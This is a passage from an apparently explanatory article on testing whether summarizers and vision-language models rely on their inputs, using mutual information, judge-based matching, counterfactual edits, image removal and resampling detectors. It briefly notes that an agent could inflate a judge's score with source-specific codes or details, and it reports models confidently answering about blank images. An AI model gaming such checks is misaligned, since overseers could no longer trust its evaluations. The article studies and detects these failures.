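The proposed remedy is to train only on problems with informative rewards. At each step, a filter ranks the problems by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 90% of the total variance. With a standard training algorithm, this raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. But on FrozenLake, a navigation game with slippery ground, the filter lowered success from 70.9% to 67.9% with a different algorithm. Its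 advantage also disappeared when the game became almost entirely random, since rewards then varied mostly by luck.

Success and traceability sometimes moved in opposite directions. One alternative filter kept every problem but only the best and worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. In a separate set of Sokoban runs, the run with the highest retrieval accuracy, 91%, had the lowest success rate, 16%. The most successful run succeeded 45% of the time, but its retrieval accuracy was only 36%, compared with 54% for the unfiltered run. A high score doesn't mean that the reasoning is good, because an agent that restates the puzzle and then writes a stock plan would also be easy to trace.

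There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to summaries. Nearly all the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Wang and colleagues tested the reasoning before each action, not a finished document. After the first step, the agent's input also includes its own earlier reasoning, so its later reasoning may match the input partly because the agent is repeating itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only proxies for mutual information.

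### Chatbot replies, answers and summaries

Researchers compared an output's probability with and without its input long before these agents existed. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) used the comparison to stop chatbots from giving the same dull replies to everything. The paper's baseline, trained on film subtitles, answered "I don't know" when asked its name or its age. Four stock sentences made up 32% of its replies, although "I don't know" occurred in only 0.45% of training sentences.

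The baseline chose the reply T with the highest probability given the message S. Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty for replies that are probable regardless of the message:

T* = argmax_T [log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)]

When λ is 1, this is the same comparison as the difference score above, with p(T) in place of the mixture. "I don't know" is a likely reply to almost any message, so the penalty removes most of its advantage. Applying the penalty to the whole reply also lowered the scores of ordinary fluent English, so Li and colleagues applied it only to the first few words. In another version, they generated a long list of candidate replies and ranked them partly by p(S | T), the probability of the message given the reply. This resembles a retrieval test because it favors replies from which one could guess the message.

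On the subtitle data, the penalty raised the number of different word pairs from 1.4% to 6.6% of the words generated. On Twitter conversations, human judges moderately preferred the ranked replies to the baseline's. But some of the new replies avoided stock phrases without being sensible answers. For example, the penalized chatbot's candidate replies to "How old are you?" included "Long."

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, applied mutual information to questions with a text attached. Their persuasion score measures how far one text c changes the model's probabilities for the possible answers a to a question q:

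ψ(c) = Σ_a p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

Here p(a | q) is the answer's probability averaged over the possible texts. Averaging ψ over those texts gives the question's susceptibility, which is the mutual information between text and answer for that question.

Du and colleagues calculated these scores for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using questions on 122 topics about real and invented people, places and things. In the model they studied most closely, answers about familiar subjects were less susceptible to the text. This suggests that a summarizer is more likely to ignore a document about a famous company than one about an unknown supplier. The scores were an imperfect guide to whether answers changed. Texts that persuaded the model to give their answer had significantly higher scores than unsuccessful ones in 59% of topics for open questions, but in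 only 34% for yes-or-no questions. To save computation, Du and colleagues looked only at next-word probabilities, so they did not test long outputs. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) addresses the amount of computation needed to average over many texts.

*COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) argues that, for whole summaries, mutual information with the source texts is a general measure of quality. It defines a good summary as one that lets a reader reach the same decision as the full text would. For any decision, the error rate has upper and lower limits that fall as mutual information rises. These limits may be loose because they have to cover every possible decision.

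COSMIC converts each source and summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fits a statistical model to estimate the mutual information between the two lists, or how much information they share. Darrin and colleagues ran classifiers on the sources and on the summaries and checked how often the results agreed. Across summarizers, mutual information correlated with this agreement at 0.56 to 0.63 on four classification tasks, including sentiment analysis. BERTScore, an established measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, did slightly better on all four. Mutual information was more useful for predicting whether a summary stayed close to the source in overall meaning.

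A newer estimator of mutual information works directly on words. Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026), in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, tested it by pairing each news summary with its own article with probability ρ, and otherwise with a random article. The mutual information should grow roughly linearly as ρ rises from 0 to 1. Their estimates did so, and in the better of their two versions they were close to zero when all the pairs were random.

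Several rival methods gave estimates that were much too low. Many of them can't reliably measure more than the logarithm of the batch size, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024. Foresti and colleagues calculate that English text as long as these summaries has an entropy of roughly 370 to 440 bits. This limit is a serious problem for ranking good summarizers, but less so for checking whether a system ignored its input, since a few bits are enough to show that the output depends on the input.

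The better version correlated at 0.74 with human ratings of consistency, meaning how well the source supports the summary. But the raters were told to penalize invented facts, which mutual information does not do. If a summarizer doubled every notice period, its summaries would all be wrong but still perfectly traceable to their sources. Darrin and colleagues add that the score can be high because of details no reader would notice or understand. Mutual information is best used as a test for ignored inputs, alongside a separate check for errors.

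### Using a judge when probabilities are hidden

Most commercial services do not let customers calculate the probability of a chosen text given a chosen input. An operator can still run a retrieval test by giving a separate model a summary and several contracts, only one of which is the source, and asking it to pick the contract that the summary describes. With eight summaries and eight contracts, independent guesses would produce four or more correct answers only about 1% of the time.

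Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler question. Their judge reads two outputs by different agents and decides whether they describe the same source. Some pairs really do, and others are shuffled. The score is:

true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1

If the judge recognizes 90% of the real pairs and rejects 80% of the shuffled ones, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A judge that always answers "same" scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Stock summaries also score about zero, because the shuffled pairs look as similar as the real ones. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that any judge's score is a lower limit on the dependence between the outputs, and only the best possible judge reaches the true value. A low score may therefore mean that the summaries are generic or that the judge is poor.

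Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on translations, summaries and scientific peer reviews. They prompted about 30 agents per dataset, some to work faithfully and others to distort the content or write generic responses. For summaries, the judge gave a pair of faithful outputs a higher score than a mixed pair about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. For peer reviews, the figure was only 54%. The question's wording mattered a great deal. When the same model was asked which output was better without seeing the source, it preferred the bad summaries on average in one news dataset.

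Robertson and Koyejo found that inserting short codes derived from the source raised the method's scores without adding anything useful. They also warn that an agent could raise its score by adding source-specific detail that no reader needs. This weakness matters for contracts because copied party names, as in the lawyer's eight summaries, would let a judge match stock text to the right contract.

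The obvious solution is to remove names, dates and reference numbers from both the summaries and the contracts before the test. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) offers a more general approach, which it uses to score peer reviews. It measures the information that two reviews share beyond what is in the reviewed paper's abstract, so a reviewer gets no credit for paraphrasing the abstract. An operator could likewise count only the information that a summary adds to the file name.

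This works because rewriting a text can't increase the information it carries about something else, a theorem known as the data-processing inequality. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) uses it as a standard for text metrics, under which removing relevant information should never raise the expected score. A summary based only on a file name can't reveal more about the liability cap than the file name does, however detailed it sounds.

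Removing names is not enough if the distractors are too different from the correct match. A judge can easily match a summary of a bottle-supply contract when the alternatives are a lease and a loan, because one stock sentence about bottles identifies it. Researchers who test image captions have the same problem. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018) uses pairs of similar images for which a captioning model wrote overlapping captions. More recently, *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) has a model write false captions that match the original in style and length but change at least one important detail. According to *JourneyBench* (2024), such distractors are often too obvious, because the model has to guess which details will conflict with the image.

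For contracts, an operator might copy the true source and change the notice period from thirty days to ninety. If a summary leaves out the notice period, the judge can't tell which version it came from. But a stock summary that always gives thirty days would pass, because it happens to match the original. So the batch also needs contracts with unusual notice periods, where the stock summary would match the wrong document.

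Even with good distractors, some accurate outputs will fail the matching test. *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) found that its generated captions were easier to match to their images than captions written by people. This is probably because the annotators described the images correctly but weren't asked to mention what made each one different. A good summary of a standard contract may be hard to match for the same reason.

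## The case for changing the input and watching the output

A retrieval test usually relies on ordinary traffic, where contracts differ in many ways at once and nobody can tell which difference affected the summary. An operator can avoid this problem by changing only the notice period in a contract and keeping the file name and prompt the same. If the notice period in the summary reliably changes to match, the summary depends on that clause.

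People who favor counterfactual perturbation argue that it follows from the definition of a grounded output as one that depends on its input. Deliberately changing the input tests that dependence directly, while similarity among outputs in natural traffic is only correlated with it.

### Tests that need no correct answer

Software engineers have long used this idea under the name metamorphic testing. An engineer may not know the correct value of sin(1.3), but sin(x) and sin(π − x) must be equal, so a program that returns different values for the two has a fault. The engineer can check the relation between the two outputs without a reference answer.

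CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 as a method for testing language software, uses two relations of this kind. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter, such as rewording a sentence, and expects the same output. In a directional test, the tester makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a restaurant review should not make a model rate the review as more positive.

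Contrast sets apply the same thinking to benchmarks. Experts make small edits to existing test questions, usually changing the right answer. A model that gives its old answer to the new question was probably relying on something other than the edited detail.

### Editing one fact

The smallest useful change is to a single fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) finds omissions in summaries by replacing one fact in the source with a plausible alternative of the same type, keeping the summary fixed, and measuring how far the summary's probability falls under a language model. If a contract's notice period changes from thirty days to ninety, a summary that gives thirty days should become less probable, while one that omits the notice period should hardly be affected.

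The probability score is an average over the summary:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(s_t | X, s_1 … s_(t−1))

X is the source, and s_1 to s_T are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up the summary S. The effect of the edit is the difference between the scores under the original source X and the edited source X′:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A small drop in the average can mean a large drop in the summary's probability. If the average falls by 0.08 for a summary of 50 tokens, the total falls by 4, and the whole summary is e⁴, or about 55, times less probable than before. Because any one replacement may be an odd choice, Karkehabadi and colleagues also average Δ over up to three replacements. This resembles the retrieval test's matrix of scores, except that the competing inputs differ in only one fact.

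They tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair included a chosen fact and the other blurred or dropped it. For example, one gave the share of primary schools doing well as "nearly three quarters" and the other as "a large share". The results below are AUROC scores, which measure the chance that a randomly chosen summary without the fact gets a stronger omission score than a randomly chosen summary with it. Guessing gives 0.5.

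| Scoring model | One replacement | Average of replacements | Replacements shuffled between examples | Fact deleted | Unrelated text deleted | Adjusted for rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.779 | 0.825 | 0.533 | 0.782 | 0.493 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.756 | 0.802 | 0.553 | 0.787 | 0.503 | 0.594 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.543 | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.764 | 0.814 | 0.533 | 0.764 | 0.527 | 0.624 |

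The shuffled replacements and unrelated deletions are controls. Both alter the source without altering the chosen fact, and both lower the score almost to chance, so the method responds to that fact and not just to any damage to the text. Scoring the summary under only the unedited source gave 0.581 to 0.603. The best rival method, which checked whether the summary implied the fact, scored 0.640, although some of the other rivals were local imitations of published systems.

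Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, which helps operators because cutting a clause is much easier than writing a convincing alternative. The method worked better on quantities (0.888 with Falcon-7B and one replacement) than on the reasons behind a decision (0.719).

The last column of the table is the most worrying. Karkehabadi and colleagues reworded the fact, aiming to keep its meaning, then measured the average effect and subtracted it from the effect of the real edit. The score dropped to about 0.6, which means much of the original signal came from the wording. In one example, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source reversed the ranking of the two summaries. Because a program generated the rewordings, some may have changed the meaning slightly, but the effect appeared with all four models.

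The result also depends on which model computes the probabilities. If the model that wrote the summary also scores it, and that model ignores the contract, the summary is equally probable under both versions and Δ is zero. If a different model does the scoring, Δ measures only whether the summary expresses the fact. A stock summary that always gives thirty days would then pass, because it disagrees with the edited contract. The 80 pairs came from human summaries and edited copies of them, so the experiment tested whether the method can recognize an omission, not whether any summarizer had ignored its source.

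Like the retrieval test, the method needs the probability of a chosen text, which most commercial services do not provide. An operator without it can send the edited contract through the whole pipeline and read the resulting summary. This requires generating a new summary for every edit, but it tests the system that customers use, including the file reader.

### When a summary does not react

A good summary leaves out most details. If an operator edits the address for notices and the summary stays the same, the summarizer may have processed the address and appropriately left it out. Karkehabadi and colleagues treat choosing which facts to include as a separate problem, so their method can show that a fact is missing but not that it should have been included.

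A good summary may omit an edited fact, so one solution is to edit terms that every competent summary would mention, such as the liability cap. Another is to edit many facts and check whether the summary changes. If a good summary has an even and independent chance of including each of ten edited facts, it would omit all ten only about once in a thousand contracts, so a summarizer whose output regularly stays the same is probably ignoring the text. An operator can also ask the system directly for a fact such as the notice period, which any adequate answer would have to include.

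A model may also treat an edit as a mistake. If the contract now requires thirty years' notice, the model may write thirty days, as if correcting a typing error. This answer would wrongly suggest that the model had not processed the clause. Karkehabadi and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring each replacement to be grammatical, plausible in context, and of the same type as the original.

Good edits can be hard to make. An automatic audit found faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, including replacements inside a longer word and edited facts that the source also stated elsewhere. Leaving out these pairs changed the results very little, but another 16 pairs needed a human check. In a contract, the notice period may appear in the termination clause, the renewal clause and a schedule at the back. If only one of them is edited, the contract contradicts itself, and it may be reasonable for a summary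 to keep the old figure.

Corrections cannot explain every failure, however. Arbel and Hoffman had contracts redrafted to favor the other side, a much larger change than a single odd figure, and their models still answered many questions as though the usual terms applied. A summarizer that "corrects" a real but unusual term is also dangerous whatever its reason, because the lawyer needs to know that this contract requires ninety days, especially if most require thirty.

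### Changing the mix of evidence

When a summary combines many sources that disagree, there may be no single fact to edit. An experimenter can instead change the balance of the sources and check whether the summary's conclusion changes with it.

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) did this with Rotten Tomatoes film reviews in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* Models read about 27 short reviews of a film and wrote a summary of the critics' opinion, and a separate program scored how positive the summary was. The researchers then varied the share of positive reviews in the input and measured how much the summary's score changed. The ideal slope was 1, meaning that a rise of 20 percentage points in positive reviews would raise the score by the same amount. A slope of 0.5 would mean that the score changed half as much as it should, and a summarizer that ignored the reviews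 would have a slope of zero.

Even the best models' summaries changed too little with the mix of reviews and too much with the order of the reviews, which should have made no difference. The summaries did depend on their input, but partly on the wrong feature of it. Most of these models were small by present standards, so the results illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

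The same study shows why natural traffic can mislead. Across different films, without any changes to the reviews, the sentiment of GPT-4's summaries had a correlation of 0.900 with the films' real ratings. For summaries by the website's staff, the correlation was 0.836, and for the best of the smaller models it was 0.788. This looks like excellent use of the reviews. But the prompt gave GPT-4 the title of each film, and a model may remember from its training that *Gigli* was a flop. Nobody can separate memory from reading by comparing one film with another. Replacing *Gigli*'s bad reviews with good ones would separate them, because the title would stay the same while the evidence changed. (GPT-4's summaries were also about four times as long as the staff's, which may have made their sentiment easier to measure.)

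DeYoung and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a model writes five deliberately varied summaries, a program estimates from the reviews how positive the summary should be, and the system keeps the summary closest to that estimate. For the PRIMERA summarizer, this raised the correlation with the real ratings from 0.780 to 0.880. For summaries of medical trials, the system can return nothing if no candidate agrees with most of the trials, which happened in roughly a third of cases with several models.

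A more drastic change is to leave the model with no relevant evidence. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations and asked for a summary of the content on a particular subtopic. In 250 cases, the subtopic fit the documents' general theme, but none of the documents discussed it. The models had instructions to write "No insights found" if nothing was relevant.

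GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in as many as 79.35% of cases, and GPT-4o in as many as 44%. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, correctly declined 71.08% of the time on news articles. Models generally declined less often as the number of documents grew, perhaps because larger sets contained more material that seemed close enough. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

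These summaries may have reported real information from the documents about something other than the requested subtopic. In Belem and colleagues' main experiment, where the documents did cover the subtopic, outright fabrication was rare among the errors. On news articles, it accounted for at most 9% of any model's errors. Much more often, the models wrote empty generalities or reported real information about something else. The test still identifies models that produce a summary whenever someone asks for one, which is a serious fault in a pipeline that searches contracts for, say, data protection terms.

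### Removing the whole input

The strongest intervention is to remove the input entirely. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly with images, because it is easy to keep a question and remove the picture.

Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without images. This share ranged from 60% to 99% between tests and was highest in medicine. On 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and about 44% without them, so the images contributed less than 18 percentage points and the questions and answer options alone accounted for the rest. This pattern held for every combination of model and test in the study.

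Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading models that were given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that mentioned visual details, and some of these explanations could not be told apart from real ones. An explanation that describes an image is therefore poor evidence that the model used one.

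An operator who removes an input should not tell the model. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the image was removed silently. Across 30 academic subjects, its accuracy was higher with silent removal in 23, lower in five, and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess becomes more cautious and stops using some of the hidden clues in the question. If so, announcing the removal would make the test underestimate how much the model can do without the input.

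Asadi and colleagues also removed images to clean up the tests. Their procedure, B-Clean, drops every question that any of the compared models can answer correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three tests, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscope questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The new figure exaggerates the problem because B-Clean had already removed every question the model answered correctly without the image. The cleaned test is meant for comparing models and is useful for that, but it is a poor measure of how well any one of them interprets images.

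A single unchanged answer is also weak evidence. Asked whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, a model may correctly answer no using the image and also answer no by default without it. Asadi and colleagues therefore propose comparing the whole distribution of answers with and without the image.

### Looking inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's internal activity reveals that it is ignoring an image it has received. They ran each question with and without the image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labeled the response with the image as mirage-like. If the response without the image stated that the model couldn't see anything, they labeled the response with the image as normal. They set aside the remaining cases as ambiguous.

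They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these labels from the activity of two open models. To stop the probes from learning only which topics cause mirages, they reworded each question four times and looked for cases in which one wording led to a mirage-like response and another didn't. If rewording a question can change whether a response mentions that the image is missing, an operator should test more than one wording.

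With such pairs, probes on one part of the network were right between 57% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and the test. A classifier that was given only the words of the response was right 45% to 67% of the time. Another type of probe, which used the difference between the activity with and without the image, reached 97% in the best case. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the labels depend on what happened in the run without the image, and this probe used data from that run.

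Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text, and in the other, it forms something like a false internal image and answers from that. Their labels are rough, since a model might use an image properly and still give the answer it would have guessed. The probes also require access to the network's internal activity, so customers of a closed commercial model can't use them.

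### Supplying the wrong image

A blank image is an easy test because even a simple program can recognize a black square. A real image that doesn't belong to the question is a harder test, and it resembles a common accident in which a pipeline attaches the wrong patient's scan.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of fault in *Detect Before You Leap*. They built a set of 19,004 samples from ten collections of visual questions, including medical scans, documents and video. They paired each question in turn with its own image, a different image from the same collection, an image from another collection, and a black image. They tested 14 models and counted a mirage whenever a model was given one of the three wrong images and answered without expressing uncertainty.

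The mirage rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0% of all samples. A quarter of the samples had the right image, so 75.0% is the highest possible rate. Three of the models reached it by answering every question that had a wrong or blank image. GPT-5.4 answered about 97% of those questions, and Claude Opus 4.8, which had the lowest rate, answered about 76%.

These rates probably overstate how often the models ignored the image. If someone asks whether there is a fracture but attaches the wrong person's X-ray, a careful radiologist would answer for that X-ray, because nothing in the request shows the mix-up. Miah and colleagues' judge looked only for uncertainty, so an accurate answer about the wrong image could count as a mirage, but this doesn't explain answers about a black square.

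Their solution is a detector that checks whether the image suits the question before the model answers. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. A CLIP network divides an image into small patches and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the detector finds the ten patches that best match the question and averages their similarity to it. For a suitable image, this similarity should rise in the later layers as the network builds up the meaning of the picture. The final score combines four measures:

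score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late-layer similarity + 0.15 × gain from early to late layers + 0.10 × slope across layers

Used alone, the detector reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%, so some wrong or blank images still got through. It correctly sorted 83.5% of samples into matching, unrelated or blank. Combining it with other signals, including the model's own assessment of the image, lowered the mirage rate to 5.9–7.2%, depending on the model.

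The detector also rejects good images. It misclassified 16.5% of samples, and mirages account for 7.5 percentage points of that. If most of the other 9 points come from matching images that it rejected, then it blocked up to 36% of legitimate questions.

Most of the benefit comes from the similarity between image and question. Using only the final similarity gave a mirage rate of 7.7%, only slightly worse than the full score. Simply asking a strong model was almost as effective. When Miah and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the image before answering, its mirage rate fell to 11.5%, and its classifications were more accurate than the detector's. Several weaker models still accepted nearly everything.

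In one large collection of chest X-rays, the detector failed completely when the wrong image was also a chest X-ray. Its AUROC was 0.497, the same as guessing, because it measures whether the image is relevant to the question, and any chest X-ray is relevant to a question about a chest X-ray. Checking the patient's identity number would be far more effective. The detector also can't tell whether the model uses an image once it has been approved, so it protects against missing and misplaced inputs but not against a model that ignores a correct one.

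### Training a model to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* explains why ordinary training permits mirages. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer A to a question Q about an image V. The loss of the best model that ignores the image exceeds that of the best model that uses it by exactly I(A;V | Q), the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

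This difference can be tiny. Suppose the correct answer to a type of question is "no" 99% of the time, and the image always determines the answer. A model that ignores the image loses only 0.08 bits per question. If "no" is correct 90% of the time, it loses 0.47 bits. Ordinary training sets also contain no blank or mismatched images, so a model never learns how to handle them.

The remedy first trains the model to pick the correct image for a question from several candidates. It then pairs each question with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and trains the model to decline to answer unless the image is correct. The training set contained 3,000 questions in all four versions.

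On 1,000 new questions, the models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images before training and 2.9% to 18.1% after. These percentages leave out the correct images, so they are not directly comparable with those of Miah and colleagues. The judge received a caption of the image the model saw and did not count an answer as a mirage if it correctly described the wrong picture. On a separate test not used in training, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point of the original.

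After training, mirages on blank images disappeared. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, which was also the hardest case for people. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such examples, compared with 13 of 140 blank ones. The trained models also sometimes declined to answer when the image was correct. For one model, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four training runs that differed only in random seed.

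General training in refusing questions did not have the same effect, which suggests that the models needed to see the wrong images during training. But training on wrong images also makes the blank-image test less informative, because a model can learn to recognize a black square without learning to read an X-ray. If a model declines to answer about every blank image but still gives stock answers about real scans, only replacing one real scan with another that has different findings will reveal the problem.

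### Outputs that change too easily

Like a lack of change, a large change in the output can be a warning sign when nothing in the input justifies it. In 2018, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that slightly altering a sentence could make a translation system produce something completely unrelated. Raunak and colleagues later showed that this happens mostly with sentences the system has memorized.

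To measure memorization, the researchers trained ten copies of a German-English translation model on different random parts of the same data. A sentence counted as memorized if models that had trained on it translated it much better than models that hadn't. They took the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 others chosen at random, and tried adding each of 30 common words, one at a time, to the beginning of each sentence. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if the original translation was acceptable and the new one had almost nothing in common with it.

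This happened with 51 of the 100 memorized sentences and only one of the random ones. Across all the added words, the memorized sentences produced 431 hallucinations and the random ones produced one. When Raunak and colleagues used a stricter definition of memorization, counting only exact matches with the reference translation, the gap shrank to eight sentences against four. The model was tiny by current standards, with 42 million parameters, but the lesson for testing is general. Judged only by how much the output changed, the memorized sentences would have looked the most sensitive to their input.

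Random sampling causes the same confusion. The imaginary summarizer that picks one of eight stock texts at random will usually give a different summary after the operator edits the contract, but it would be just as likely to do so if the operator reran the original.

An operator can decide beforehand what should change in the output, then compare the result with that of a harmless edit. For example, they can prepare three versions of a contract: the original, a copy with the notice clause reworded, and a copy with the notice period changed from thirty days to ninety. A grounded summary should say thirty days for the first two and ninety for the third, with the other terms unchanged throughout. Over several runs of each version, an unstable system's summaries will change as often after the rewording as after the real edit. A random summarizer might occasionally say ninety days, but equally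 often for all three versions.

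## The case for sampling the same input several times

An operator who edits contracts has to allow for random variation between runs. Another family of detectors uses this variation as its main evidence. The operator submits the same contract several times with random sampling on and compares the answers. If they disagree, the content is probably invented. Similar answers are reassuring in this test, even though they are a warning when the contracts differ.

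In theory, a model will repeat an answer it has learned but give different answers when it is guessing. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked four times for the capital of Canada and answers Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver and Toronto. Even a reader who doesn't know that the capital is Ottawa can tell that at least half of these answers are wrong.

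### SelfCheckGPT

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. For each subject, they generated one main passage with randomness turned off and 20 more with it turned on. They then checked each sentence of the main passage against the other 20.

They tried five ways of checking, including word counts and a model trained to recognize contradictions. The best was to ask a chatbot whether each sample supported the sentence:

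score = (1/N) Σ xₙ

Here N is the number of samples, and xₙ is 0 if sample n supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the reply is unclear. A sentence that only five of 20 samples support scores 0.75, which suggests that the model made it up.

Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing would score about 73 and a perfect detector would score 100. The chatbot version scored 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the best measure based on GPT-3's word probabilities. Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. The correlation with human ratings of whole passages was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20.

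Manakul and colleagues also checked the passages against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, and the correlation rose to 0.86. Someone running a summarizer always has the source document, so resampling is a second-best way to find unsupported statements. Resampling is more useful when there is no source or the source is too long to check against.

### Semantic entropy

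Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the samples disagree in meaning. They first sample several answers to the same question, then group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that whenever one is true, the other must be true as well. A language model makes this judgment with the question in view, so "thirty days" and "the notice period is thirty days" go in the same group. The last step is to calculate the entropy over the groups:

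SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of samples in group c. Suppose an operator asks ten times for the notice period in a contract. Seven answers give thirty days, two give sixty and one gives ninety:

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.16 bits

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0 bits, and ten with different meanings would score log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the score by this maximum, which gives 0.35 for the notice period. Farquhar and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the same example would score 0.80 on their scale. Their main version weights each group by the probability the model assigned to its answers, but counting the answers worked about as well and requires only the text.

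Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one case, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The program treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

Across five sets of questions and six models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The researchers withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. The method's best-known results therefore concern recalling facts from memory and provide little evidence about whether a model uses a document.

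### Summaries and other long outputs

Entailment between whole summaries is too strict a test. Ten accurate summaries of one contract might each mention a different minor clause. No two would entail each other, so they would form ten groups and get the highest possible entropy. Some variation is also normal. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) studies how summaries vary when the input stays fixed and recommends evaluating summarizers over several runs, with confidence intervals.

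For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. They then sampled new answers to each question and calculated the entropy of those answers.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* that a simpler method usually works better. It splits only the main response into claims and measures how strongly each of the other samples entails each claim. On biographies and on science and geography questions, its AUROC was the highest or within 0.01 of the highest for all ten combinations of model and dataset. The best scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, and using more than five samples added almost nothing. Removing the least consistent half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims in biographies raised its accuracy from 72% to about 90%.

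The question method scored only 0.56 to 0.65, partly because some claims don't make good questions. To check the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, for example, one could ask for her profession, but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the answers could differ every time and all be correct.

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) combines the two approaches. The method checks whether other samples support a claim, then asks the model short questions about it in a separate session and looks for contradictions. Its average AUROC was 0.864 on biographies and 0.740 on a broader set of topics, compared with 0.833 and 0.723 for support from other samples alone. A score based only on uncertainty in the short answers reached 0.705 and 0.600, so the questions are useful mainly as a supplement.

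In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paraphrase the question before sampling, which also tests whether the answer stays the same when only the wording changes.

All of these results are for question answering rather than summarization. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers both tasks and compares 16 detectors on the same outputs from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Resampling methods used five samples per input. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the models.

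| Detector | What it needs | News summaries | Answers from retrieved documents | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Samples and probabilities | 0.52–0.56 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.60–0.63 (two models) |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Samples | 0.59–0.70 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Perplexity | One output and its probabilities | 0.54–0.64 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.66–0.83 |
| SAPLMA, a trained classifier | Internal activity and labelled examples | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.86–0.93 |

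On summaries, semantic entropy was barely better than guessing. SelfCheckGPT did somewhat better, but none of the 16 detectors scored above 0.70. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, beat semantic entropy in nearly every case and needs no extra samples. These scores are for detecting errors of any kind, and the methods might rank differently on a test of whether models failed to use the document.

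Combining signals may help. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595 on a mixed benchmark, while a detector that used it as one of 31 features reached 0.825.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

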